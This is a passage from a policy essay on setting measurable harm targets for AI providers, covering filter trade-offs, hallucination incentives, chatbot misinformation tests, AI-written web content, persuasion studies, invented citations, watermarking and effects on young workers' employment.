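Suppose a provider's product gives a billion answers a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. That is 100,000 harmful answers. The provider installs a filter that catches 99 per cent of them but also wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of harmless answers:

harmful answers missed: 1% × 100,000 = 1,000

harmless answers blocked: 0.1% × 999,900,000 ≈ 1,000,000.

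The filter blocks about ten harmless answers for every harmful one it stops. If each wrongly blocked answer costs its user ten cents' worth of time, the filter costs users $100,000 a day and stops 99,000 harms, or about $1 per harm. Preventing almost any harm serious enough to include in a target is worth far more than that.

Now suppose the provider can make the filter stricter, so that it catches 99.9 per cent of harmful answers but blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones. The change would stop 900 more harms a day and block about 9 million more harmless answers. The extra cost would be $900,000, or $1,000 for each extra harm prevented. With a disproportion factor of 10, the provider would have to adopt the stricter filter if each harm did at least $100 of damage. The provider could refuse if a typical harm wasted ten minutes of someone's time, but not if it was a fraud that cost the victim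 $2,000.

Unlike this calculation, HSE's method counts only the costs that fall on the company, not those that fall on the public. Applied to AI, that rule would make almost any filter compulsory, because it would ignore users' wasted time, which is the main cost of a strict filter. A regulator that borrows the test should count the users' costs too.

When harms are rare, a filter blocks many more harmless answers for each harm it prevents. If only one answer in 10 million is harmful, there are 100 harmful answers a day. The first filter stops 99 of them but still blocks a million harmless answers, about 10,000 for each harm prevented. Better design can reduce this trade-off. In the original example, a slower second check on the 1.1 million blocked answers might release 90 per cent of the harmless ones and, by mistake, 1 per cent of the harmful ones. Wrongly blocked answers would then fall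 from a million to 100,000, while missed harms would rise from 1,000 to 1,990.

No filter in these examples blocks every harmful output, so a rule forbidding all of them would put the provider in breach every day. The rule for a prohibited harm should therefore apply to the provider's conduct. For example, a provider must not offer a tool for undressing people in photographs, or leave a known gap open because closing it is expensive. The provider must also treat each case that gets through as a fault to correct, however few there are.

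### Whether false answers are avoidable

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that language models' tendency to make things up is only partly inevitable. This weakens the objection a provider might raise that no one can hold it to a limit. The researchers asked one leading model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong.

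Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Such a model can also be used to judge whether a statement is valid, by checking whether it gives the statement more than a certain probability. They proved that the model's rate of false statements must be at least about twice its error rate on these judgments, apart from correction terms that are usually small. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model whose training text doesn't include a person's birthday can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

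They also derived a minimum error rate for such facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

But it applies only to a model that has just finished this first stage, which trains the model to match the text it learns from. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a calculator and a list of questions with known answers, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else.

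Models keep guessing after further training largely because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, so a fluent invention can score higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

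The proposed remedy is to tell the model how confident it must be and to penalise errors accordingly. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90 per cent, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 70 per cent sure then expects

0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points

from answering, so it should abstain. At 95 per cent it expects 0.5 points and should answer.

Later experiments suggest this kind of incentive works. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested a method that combines an instruction to abstain with other safeguards. On 50 questions, false answers fell to between 0 and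 4 per cent across three models, but two of them also declined to answer 10 per cent of the questions they could have answered.

Those figures come from older models, such as GPT-4o, and 50 questions can't establish a very low error rate. Even a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6 per cent. To be reasonably sure that a product errs less than once in 10,000 answers, a tester would need it to answer about 30,000 questions without a mistake.

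Abstaining doesn't remove every error. A model that answers only when it is at least 90 per cent sure, and judges its own confidence perfectly, will still be wrong in up to a tenth of the cases near that threshold. It may also have learned a falsehood from its training text. Letting it search the web helps, but Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing. A target of zero false answers would therefore require a product that rarely answered. But a provider can avoid many false answers while making its product only somewhat less useful, so it can't cite the inevitability of some errors as a reason to set no limit.

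### Models that no provider controls

Abstaining prevents accidents, but it does little about people who want false content, because they can run an open model without the developer's filter. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences beyond making models behave well and restricting access to them.

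If 40,000 of the 100,000 harmful answers in the first filter example come from deliberate misuse, the share Li and colleagues found in recorded incidents, the filter blocks 39,600 of them. If half of the blocked users get what they want from an open model, 19,800 harms happen there instead. The provider truthfully reports a 99 per cent reduction, but total harm falls only from 100,000 to 20,800, or by 79 per cent. Making the filter ten times better could prevent at most another 900 harms.

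Accidental harms don't move to other products in this way. If one product doesn't invent a case for a lawyer, the lawyer won't look for another that will. One provider's target can therefore reduce accidental harms much more than deliberate ones. For deliberate harms, the target should cover only what the provider's own product contributes.

### Refusal, red lines, managed harm and resilience

Some people would rather reject an activity than negotiate how much harm it may do. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, reports that American voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. The measures were in ten states, with 21 in Ohio. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. In Piqua, Ohio, voters removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a $1 billion Meta data centre. The only exception was Harwood,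 North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. In an exit poll, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

Texas may go further. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a moratorium on data centres until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Her defeated opponent, Greg Abbott, had already told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits in September. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes a milder proposal by Senator-elect James Talarico to end a Texas sales tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state nearly $3.3 billion.

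Residents who can refuse a data centre can also demand better terms, which is much harder once it is built. A refusal may only move the data centre to a town with less political power, and it does nothing about fake images or lost work. But moving elsewhere is harder than it was, since Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. Even under HSE's method, lasting public opposition can be a ground for a ban. A moratorium is easiest to defend if it ends when specified laws pass, because companies then know what would lift it.

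Supporters of binding red lines want to forbid only certain harms, whatever the benefits. Their opponents worry that such rules rest on far-fetched scenarios and ignore costs. HSE makes a similar criticism of absolute limits, which may lead regulators to overestimate risks systematically and impose disproportionate costs. A long list of red lines would certainly have this fault. For a short list, having no cost test is the main advantage, because a company can always produce a calculation that makes one more exception look worthwhile, and the girl in a fake image shouldn't have to refute it each time.

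Managing harm means accepting some of it, and the people who bear it usually haven't agreed to do so. Providers can easily come to treat a tolerable level as permission to cause that much harm. This objection is serious when the provider and its users get all the benefits. HSE's rule partly answers it by requiring further reductions below the limit unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Refusing to set a level wouldn't help the victims, since the harm would continue and nobody would have to report it. But the objection does justify compensating identifiable victims for the harm that remains, and setting stricter limits on harm to non-users than to users, as HSE sets a stricter limit for the public than for workers.

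Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by people and organisations. They criticise those who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, a group in which they include industry critics who focus on slowing AI down. They also criticise those who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to protect them from disruption. They favour using many defences at once and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

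Resilience can make the victims pay for a problem that others created, as when magazines buy software to screen AI-written stories and schools redesign their exams. This is the original externality in another form, and it gives providers less reason to reduce the harm. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that schools and magazines have to adapt anyway, because open models will remain in use whatever any provider does. That is a convincing reason to adapt, but it doesn't settle who should pay. The party best placed to prevent the damage need not be the one that bears the cost. Coase's farmer, for example, could leave his field unplanted at the cattle-raiser's expense. Kapoor and colleagues' article announces a new research organisation and doesn't yet estimate what resilience would cost or how much harm it would prevent, so a regulator can't assume that resilience would make limits on providers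 unnecessary.

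## Measuring misinformation and the burden of checking

A court case invented by a chatbot can spread to a website, then to readers who believe it and a lawyer who has to look it up. A regulator could measure the harm at any of these points by testing model output, counting false claims in circulation, surveying what people believe, or adding up the hours others spend checking. Model output is the easiest to test and the part a provider controls most directly. But an invented case doesn't harm third parties until somebody passes it on, so a low error rate in a test doesn't guarantee that there will be little harm outside it.

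### What chatbots say about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, and were not chosen to provoke errors. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. For each answer, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues with accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and opinions added by the assistant.

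They found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of answers, but only 20 per cent had a significant problem with accuracy. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 per cent, which includes answers that cited nothing or cited a page that didn't support them. Gemini raised the average, with significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, against 37 per cent for Copilot, 36 for ChatGPT and 30 for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34 per cent. Results varied even more by question. Leaving sourcing aside, 9 per cent of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup had significant issues, compared with 48 per cent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war.

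The broadcasters had an interest in the result because they compete with the assistants for audiences and were judging the use of their own reporting. But an assistant's mistakes can reduce trust in the broadcaster whose reporting it used. In a BBC survey, 42 per cent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. The assistants were also improving. In the BBC's part of the test, 37 per cent of answers had significant issues, down from 51 per cent in an earlier round. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), although the models behind the assistants had changed.

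NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests chatbots more often and more aggressively. As its *AI False Claims Monitor* explains, each round uses ten false claims that are spreading online and asks about each in three ways. One prompt is a neutral question, another assumes the claim is true, and the last comes from someone who wants to produce misinformation and may try to get round the safeguards. An answer counts as misinformation if it repeats the claim, even with a caveat urging caution. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compared two rounds covering ten leading chatbots:

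| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

False answers nearly doubled, but correct answers also rose because the chatbots refused far fewer prompts. Among the prompts they answered, the false share rose from 26 per cent (18 out of 69) to 35 per cent. A provider could meet a limit on false answers alone by refusing every prompt, so a target also needs to record refusals. The false share fell to a little over 28 per cent across 11 chatbots in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard ran another round in May but gave no rate in its public summary.

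NewsGuard profits when these rates look high, because it sells testing services and its database of false claims to AI companies. It also now offers its own news chatbot, which it advertises by citing other chatbots' failures. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends the hostile prompts by saying that some real users are propagandists. That justifies a stress test, but an average over the three kinds of prompt would describe real use only if a third of users were propagandists.

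Prompts and scoring can greatly change the result. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33 per cent of answers. A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids* tested four chatbots with 13 prompts about such claims, including five from NewsGuard. Each prompt was repeated from two countries with four separate users. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 per cent, supported the false claim. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation. They also found that chatbots mostly cited the Pravda sites when asked very specific questions that no reliable outlet had covered. An average over popular topics would miss errors of this kind, because they cluster where good reporting is scarce.

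None of these rates has a baseline, and search engines also led people to falsehoods before chatbots existed. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a comparison of chatbots and search that the American broadcaster NPR carried out with NewsGuard in July 2026. The researchers took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran and asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The researchers counted a search as a failure only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots left the story unchallenged less often than searches failed by this measure, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google objected that such questions are rare, which is fair, but the comparison still shows that the same error rate can be better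 or worse depending on what people would have used instead.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, avoids some of these problems by asking leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it found that none repeated the central falsehood on the more sensitive civic questions. They more often gave outdated figures or presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A test built around propaganda would miss these errors, even though they could cost someone a benefit payment. However, Full Fact (2026) also found that several models repeated false claims already circulating online, both before and after it published corrections.

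The measured error rate for the same set of answers depends on how an error is defined. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* examined 500 answers about orthodontics and found hallucinations in 89.8 per cent under a permissive definition and 74.2 per cent under a strict one. The difference came from 78 answers whose only fault was a citation that the researchers could not assess. A provider could therefore meet a target by getting the regulator to change the definition, without improving its product.

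### How much AI-made material circulates

Model output can affect third parties when someone publishes it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimated that about 24 per cent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. They used 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

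Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) drew on the same archive and used one of the same detectors, yet found signs of AI on only about 10 per cent of English-language pages. Visokay and colleagues put the figure for English-only pages at 33 per cent. To see how this can happen, let p be the true share of AI pages, s the share of those that the detector catches, and e the share of human pages that it flags by mistake. The share it flags is then

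f = p × s + (1 − p) × e, so p = (f − e) ÷ (s − e).

Pages from before ChatGPT provide a rough guide to e, the share of human-written pages wrongly flagged as AI, because people wrote nearly all of them. Pew Research Center flagged about 1 per cent of .com pages from 2021. If f, the share of all pages flagged, is 10 per cent and e is 1 per cent, a detector that catches 90 per cent of AI pages implies a true share of about 10 per cent. One that catches half implies 18 per cent. The true share would be 33 per cent only if the detector caught just 28 per cent of AI pages.

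Missed pages may therefore explain part of the gap, but a different cut-off probably explains more. Among pages from before 2022, Visokay and colleagues' uncorrected detector flagged substantially more than their model estimated involved AI, which suggests that it was set to flag weaker signs of AI. They corrected for this by estimating error rates separately for different languages, lengths and kinds of site. The correction matters most outside English. Their second detector, Binoculars, caught only 15 per cent of AI text in a test with other languages, so they used it only on English pages.

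Both figures also describe the whole stock of pages, most of which are older than the models. The Next Web (2026) notes that Pew found signs of AI on more than a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's launch. A regulator should use new pages to find out what people are writing now, and the whole stock to find out what readers or future models will be exposed to.

Neither figure measures misinformation. Many of the web's least-linked sites belong to small businesses, and a business that uses a chatbot to edit its price list harms nobody. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them and found AI text on 27.5 per cent of pages in the least central group, against 11.6 per cent in the most central. The two least central groups accounted for 79 per cent of the growth in AI text. Only 6 per cent of pages on American government and university domains contained it. AI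 text has therefore spread fastest where each page probably has the fewest readers, although links are an imperfect guide to readership.

Detectors are also much better at estimating AI use across many texts than at judging a single text. If a detector is known to wrongly flag 1 per cent of human writing, a researcher can correct an overall estimate for that error, but the correction can't show whether a particular story was wrongly flagged. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

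AI-generated election material is smaller in volume and better documented. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) reports nearly 170 advertisements in the American midterm campaign by early October 2026. By the middle of the month, the Wesleyan Media Project, which monitors political advertising, had found more than 220, most of them without a disclosure, according to *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (Raw Story, 2026). Spending on them had passed $137 million by 19 October, or roughly $600,000 per advertisement. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that the vast majority of the advertisements came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in fictional scenes.

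Counts of political advertisements made with AI cover paid advertising, which leaves records, but miss fakes that people share privately or that nobody recognises. They also count an obvious cartoon the same as a convincing false confession. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, judged shortly before the vote that the effect on voters was still unknown. The number of advertisements therefore measures how campaigns use AI, but it is a poor measure of harm.

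### What people come to believe

Experiments can show whether AI changes minds, but not how often it does so in ordinary life. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation. The researchers varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and whether it had personal details about the participant.

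Extra training for persuasion increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Giving models information about the person had much less effect. The most persuasive strategy was to fill the conversation with factual claims, but the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. When GPT-4o was told to persuade with information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a voter at home may stop after one reply.

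In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99 per cent of them true and none false.

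In both studies, people responded to evidence or to what looked like evidence. A model arguing against a conspiracy theory has plenty of true evidence to use, but a model pushed to produce as many claims as possible for any political position will run short and start including false ones. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues (2026) told a model to argue for conspiracy theories, and it raised belief about as much as arguing against them had lowered it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened this effect. Limiting false claims in persuasive conversations would therefore mostly stop the harmful ones, while limiting persuasiveness would stop useful conversations too.

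Many researchers nevertheless doubt that generative AI will change public beliefs much. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that the fears are overblown. Besides the distribution bottleneck mentioned earlier, they pointed to a lack of demand. The web already held far more misinformation than anyone could read, and a small group of people who seek it out did most of the reading. They also thought better fakes would change little, since crude ones already satisfy people who want to believe them, and they saw little evidence that messages tailored to individuals are much more persuasive.

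Much of the later evidence supports their argument. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined 78 political deepfakes from that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections in 2024. The growth of AI text on sites that few others link to also fits the argument, as does Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that personal details added little to persuasion.

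But distribution is not a barrier for campaigns that can buy an audience, as the $137 million shows, or reach one through existing news outlets. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets, until OpenAI detected the operation. A chatbot with a large audience also answers people directly, so when it is wrong, neither low demand for misinformation nor limited distribution protects them. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, which Advanced Television cites, found that 10 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news.

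The argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt that large numbers of anonymous false articles will change what the public believes, but it is weaker for paid advertising and for chatbots themselves. As a basis for a safety target, it also leaves out a large part of the harm. Simon, Altay and Mercier are mainly concerned with whether people are deceived, but an editor who spends an hour on a worthless submission before rejecting it loses that hour without being deceived.

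### How cheap text moves work to other people

Before generative AI, the effort of writing something plausible deterred many worthless submissions. Suppose a software project pays $500 for each valid report of a security flaw, and a careless sender has a 2 per cent chance of success, so the expected reward is $10. If a plausible report takes five hours to write, sending it isn't worth the trouble, but if a chatbot writes it in two minutes, the sender can profitably submit dozens. People at the project still have to spend time reading them all.

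This happened to curl, a widely used program for transferring data between computers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written that more than 15 per cent of reported flaws were once real, but fewer than 5 per cent were in 2025. If each report takes volunteers three hours in total to check, finding one real flaw takes an average of less than 20 hours at the old rate and more than 60 at the new one. Stenberg stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026, which removed the incentive for careful senders as well as careless ones.

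A model's errors can enter the public record through scientific references. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found that 35 of the 176 references GPT-4o gave in literature reviews on mental health, about 20 per cent, did not exist. The rate was 6 per cent for depression, which is heavily researched, and 28 and 29 per cent for two less familiar disorders. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested three newer models, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, on the care of critically ill neurological patients. Of their 300 references, 85, or 28 per cent, did not exist, and another 80 contained some other inaccuracy.

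Far fewer fabricated references reach publication. In early 2026, about one biomedical paper in 277 reportedly contained one. The two rates have different denominators, since the first is based on references that a model produced on request and the second on published papers, most of whose authors probably never asked a model for references. But the second rate is the better indicator of harm to third parties, because it counts papers whose fabricated references got past authors, reviewers and editors. At a million papers a year, it would mean about 3,600 papers with at least one reference that doesn't exist.

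It also understates the work, because editors have to check genuine references as well as false ones. If a paper has 40 references and each takes two minutes to look up, checking one paper takes 80 minutes. With one paper in 277 affected, an editor would need about 370 hours to find a single case. Software can do much of this by looking up the digital identifier that most articles carry. When the orthodontics researchers checked 143 of these identifiers by hand, their results matched their program's every time. But the program must also compare titles, because 64 per cent of the identifiers that GPT-4o attached to invented references led to real, unrelated articles. Looking up a reference also can't show whether a real article supports the sentence that cites it.

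*Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that an invented reference can amount to fabricated data when the references are themselves the data, as in a literature review. Treating such references as misconduct would shift some of the burden back onto authors who fail to check them.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The list had passed 1,000 cases by 2026. In June 2025, the English High Court found that 18 of the 45 cases cited in a claim against a bank did not exist. The opposing lawyers and the judge have to look for each cited case, and it takes longer to be sure that a case doesn't exist than to find one that does. The Canadian lawyer mentioned earlier had to pay some of the extra costs herself.

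The count of court decisions rises when more lawyers submit fabricated material, but also when judges become more alert to it or more willing to mention it in writing. Checking a random sample of filings the same way each year would separate these causes.

Ordinary readers mostly don't check AI answers. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). They aren't necessarily being lazy, since journalists in the EBU test reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, which is more than most people would spend on a casual question. But when users pass on unchecked answers, they leave the checking to the people who receive them.

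### Labels and watermarks

If people could tell at once that AI had made something, checking might take much less work. A watermark is meant to make this possible by leaving a hidden pattern in the output. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposes a method in which a secret rule marks part of the vocabulary as "green" before the model chooses each word, and the model favours the green words. If the rule marks half the vocabulary, a person who doesn't know it will use about 100 green words in a 200-word text, with a standard deviation of about 7. A watermarked text might contain 140, which is almost impossible by chance.

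The watermark fades as people edit the text. If someone rewrites it until only 110 words are green, the count is 1.4 standard deviations above the average, and about one human text in 12 would score as high. Short answers contain too few words for a clear result, and a factual answer may leave the model little choice of wording. Anyone who runs an open model can leave the watermark out. For images and video, providers can attach a signed record of how the file was made, but a screenshot doesn't include that record.

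Watermarks are therefore most useful against accidents and casual misuse. Providers could still do much better at identifying material their own systems generated. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed reports that the chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

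Visible labels have a different problem, because readers treat them as a warning about quality. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether AI or a person had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Such labels therefore do little to stop false stories while also reducing trust in true ones. Labelling also depends on the people who have the most reason to avoid it. Many of the AI-made advertisements that Franz and Ridout tracked carried no disclosure, because American rules vary from state to state.

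Partial labelling might even make unlabelled fakes more convincing. Constant warnings might make people doubt real footage, a worry that experts raised before the midterms in Josephine Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026). Watermarking is a reasonable requirement because it is easy to verify whether a provider does it. But a target that required only watermarking would not measure whether it worked.

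### Indicators fit for a target

A usable indicator has to respond to what providers do, have a plausible baseline and relate to a harm to third parties. The share of AI text on the web fails because most of that text may be harmless. Surveys of belief fail because too many other things affect what people believe. Both are still worth tracking, along with counts of election advertisements, because a regulator could use a sudden change to decide where to look. Four other indicators are better suited to limits or triggers.

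| Indicator | Baseline | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references per 1,000 that users ask for | The provider's rate at the start | A limit for each provider |
| False claims that news answers attribute to a named person or outlet, per 10,000 answers | The rate in search results for the same questions | A limit for each provider |
| Share of its own images, audio and video that a provider's tool recognises after cropping or compression | The share at the start | A minimum for each provider |
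| Hours that a fixed panel of journals, courts and software projects spend checking submissions | Hours before chatbots, from records where they exist | A trigger for review |

Evaluators should measure the two rates on questions from real use and record refusals separately. A standard set of hostile prompts can supplement these questions, but averaging the two sets of results would hide how the system performs on each.

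Hours spent checking come closest to measuring the actual burden, but no single provider can control them, and the panel usually can't tell which product wrote a submission. The target should still include them, because a provider can meet limits on its product's output while the burden remains. Suppose users ask a product for 10 million references a month, and 20 per cent of the references it gives are invented. If 1 per cent of the invented references end up in documents that users send to others, that makes 20,000. At half an hour each, checking them takes 10,000 hours.

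The provider then cuts its rate of invented references from 20 to 2 per cent. If users stay as careful as before, the time other people spend checking invented references falls to 1,000 hours. But users have less reason to check a more reliable product. If they now let 3 per cent of the invented references through, 6,000 reach other people, who spend 3,000 hours checking them. That is still a large improvement, but the provider would report a 90 per cent reduction when the time other people spend checking had fallen by only 70 per cent.

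## Measuring effects on work

Lost work is the hardest of these harms to attribute to AI, because measuring it requires a comparison with a labour market without AI, which nobody has observed since late 2022. An editor can count the hours she spends checking invented references, but employers keep no record of the people they would have hired if chatbots did not exist. Much of the loss may consist of jobs that never opened, which are harder to notice than a translator's loss of existing clients. A graduate who sends out eighty applications and hears nothing can't tell whether the reason was AI, high interest rates or his own CV.

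### Estimating employment without AI

Most researchers get round the missing baseline by comparing two groups of workers, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose the employment of young people in jobs that AI could do much of, such as customer service, falls from 100 to 92. Over the same years, employment of people the same age in jobs that AI hardly touches, such as construction, rises from 100 to 105. If the first group would have grown as fast as the second without AI, the effect is

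(92 − 100) − (105 − 100) = −13 points.

Comparing the first group only with its own past would give −8 and miss the growth it never had.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have grown equally fast, and there are good reasons to doubt it. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic were starting to cut back. The table uses invented figures to show how such events would change the estimate.

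| What else happened | Level exposed jobs would have reached without AI | True effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 105 | −13 |
| Interest rates cost exposed jobs 4 points more than other jobs | 101 | −9 |
| Exposed jobs started 5 points too high because of over-hiring | 100 | −8 |
| AI added 3 points to the comparison group | 102 | −10 |
| AI took 3 points from the comparison group | 108 | −16 |

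If the middle three happened together, exposed jobs would have reached only 93 without AI, and AI's true effect would be 1 point instead of 13.

AI can increase employment in the comparison group by diverting people there from exposed jobs. When someone who would have become a junior programmer trains as an electrician instead, the exposed group has one fewer worker and the comparison group has one more. The gap widens by two, but the same number of people have jobs. A gap of 13 points therefore doesn't mean that 13 in every 100 young people are out of work.

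Researchers also have to decide which jobs count as exposed. They usually start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) asked people and GPT-4 whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. In the common version of their score, a task counts as 1 if the model could do this alone, ½ if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with four tasks scored 1, four scored ½ and two scored 0 has an average score of (4 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6.

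The score is a judgment about what a model could speed up. It doesn't show whether anyone uses AI for the task, or whether faster work means fewer workers. If developers write software in half the time, firms need half as many developers when customers order the same amount as before, but one and a half times as many when customers order three times as much.

### American payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) applied this kind of comparison to records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms with continuous records from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure and divided them into five groups.

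Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. In the data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15 per cent. Older workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

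The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. A wave of layoffs would have had the opposite effect. Base pay changed little, although the records omit bonuses and shares.

The researchers then tested the main rival explanations. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records since 2018.

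| Adjustment | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates seem to explain almost nothing, but the measure of sensitivity to them comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. The adjustment for education is harder to interpret. The pandemic may have damaged recent graduates' schooling, in which case the adjustment rightly removes an effect unrelated to AI. But AI is also good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so the adjustment may remove part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the figures with and without the education adjustment as the ends of a range.

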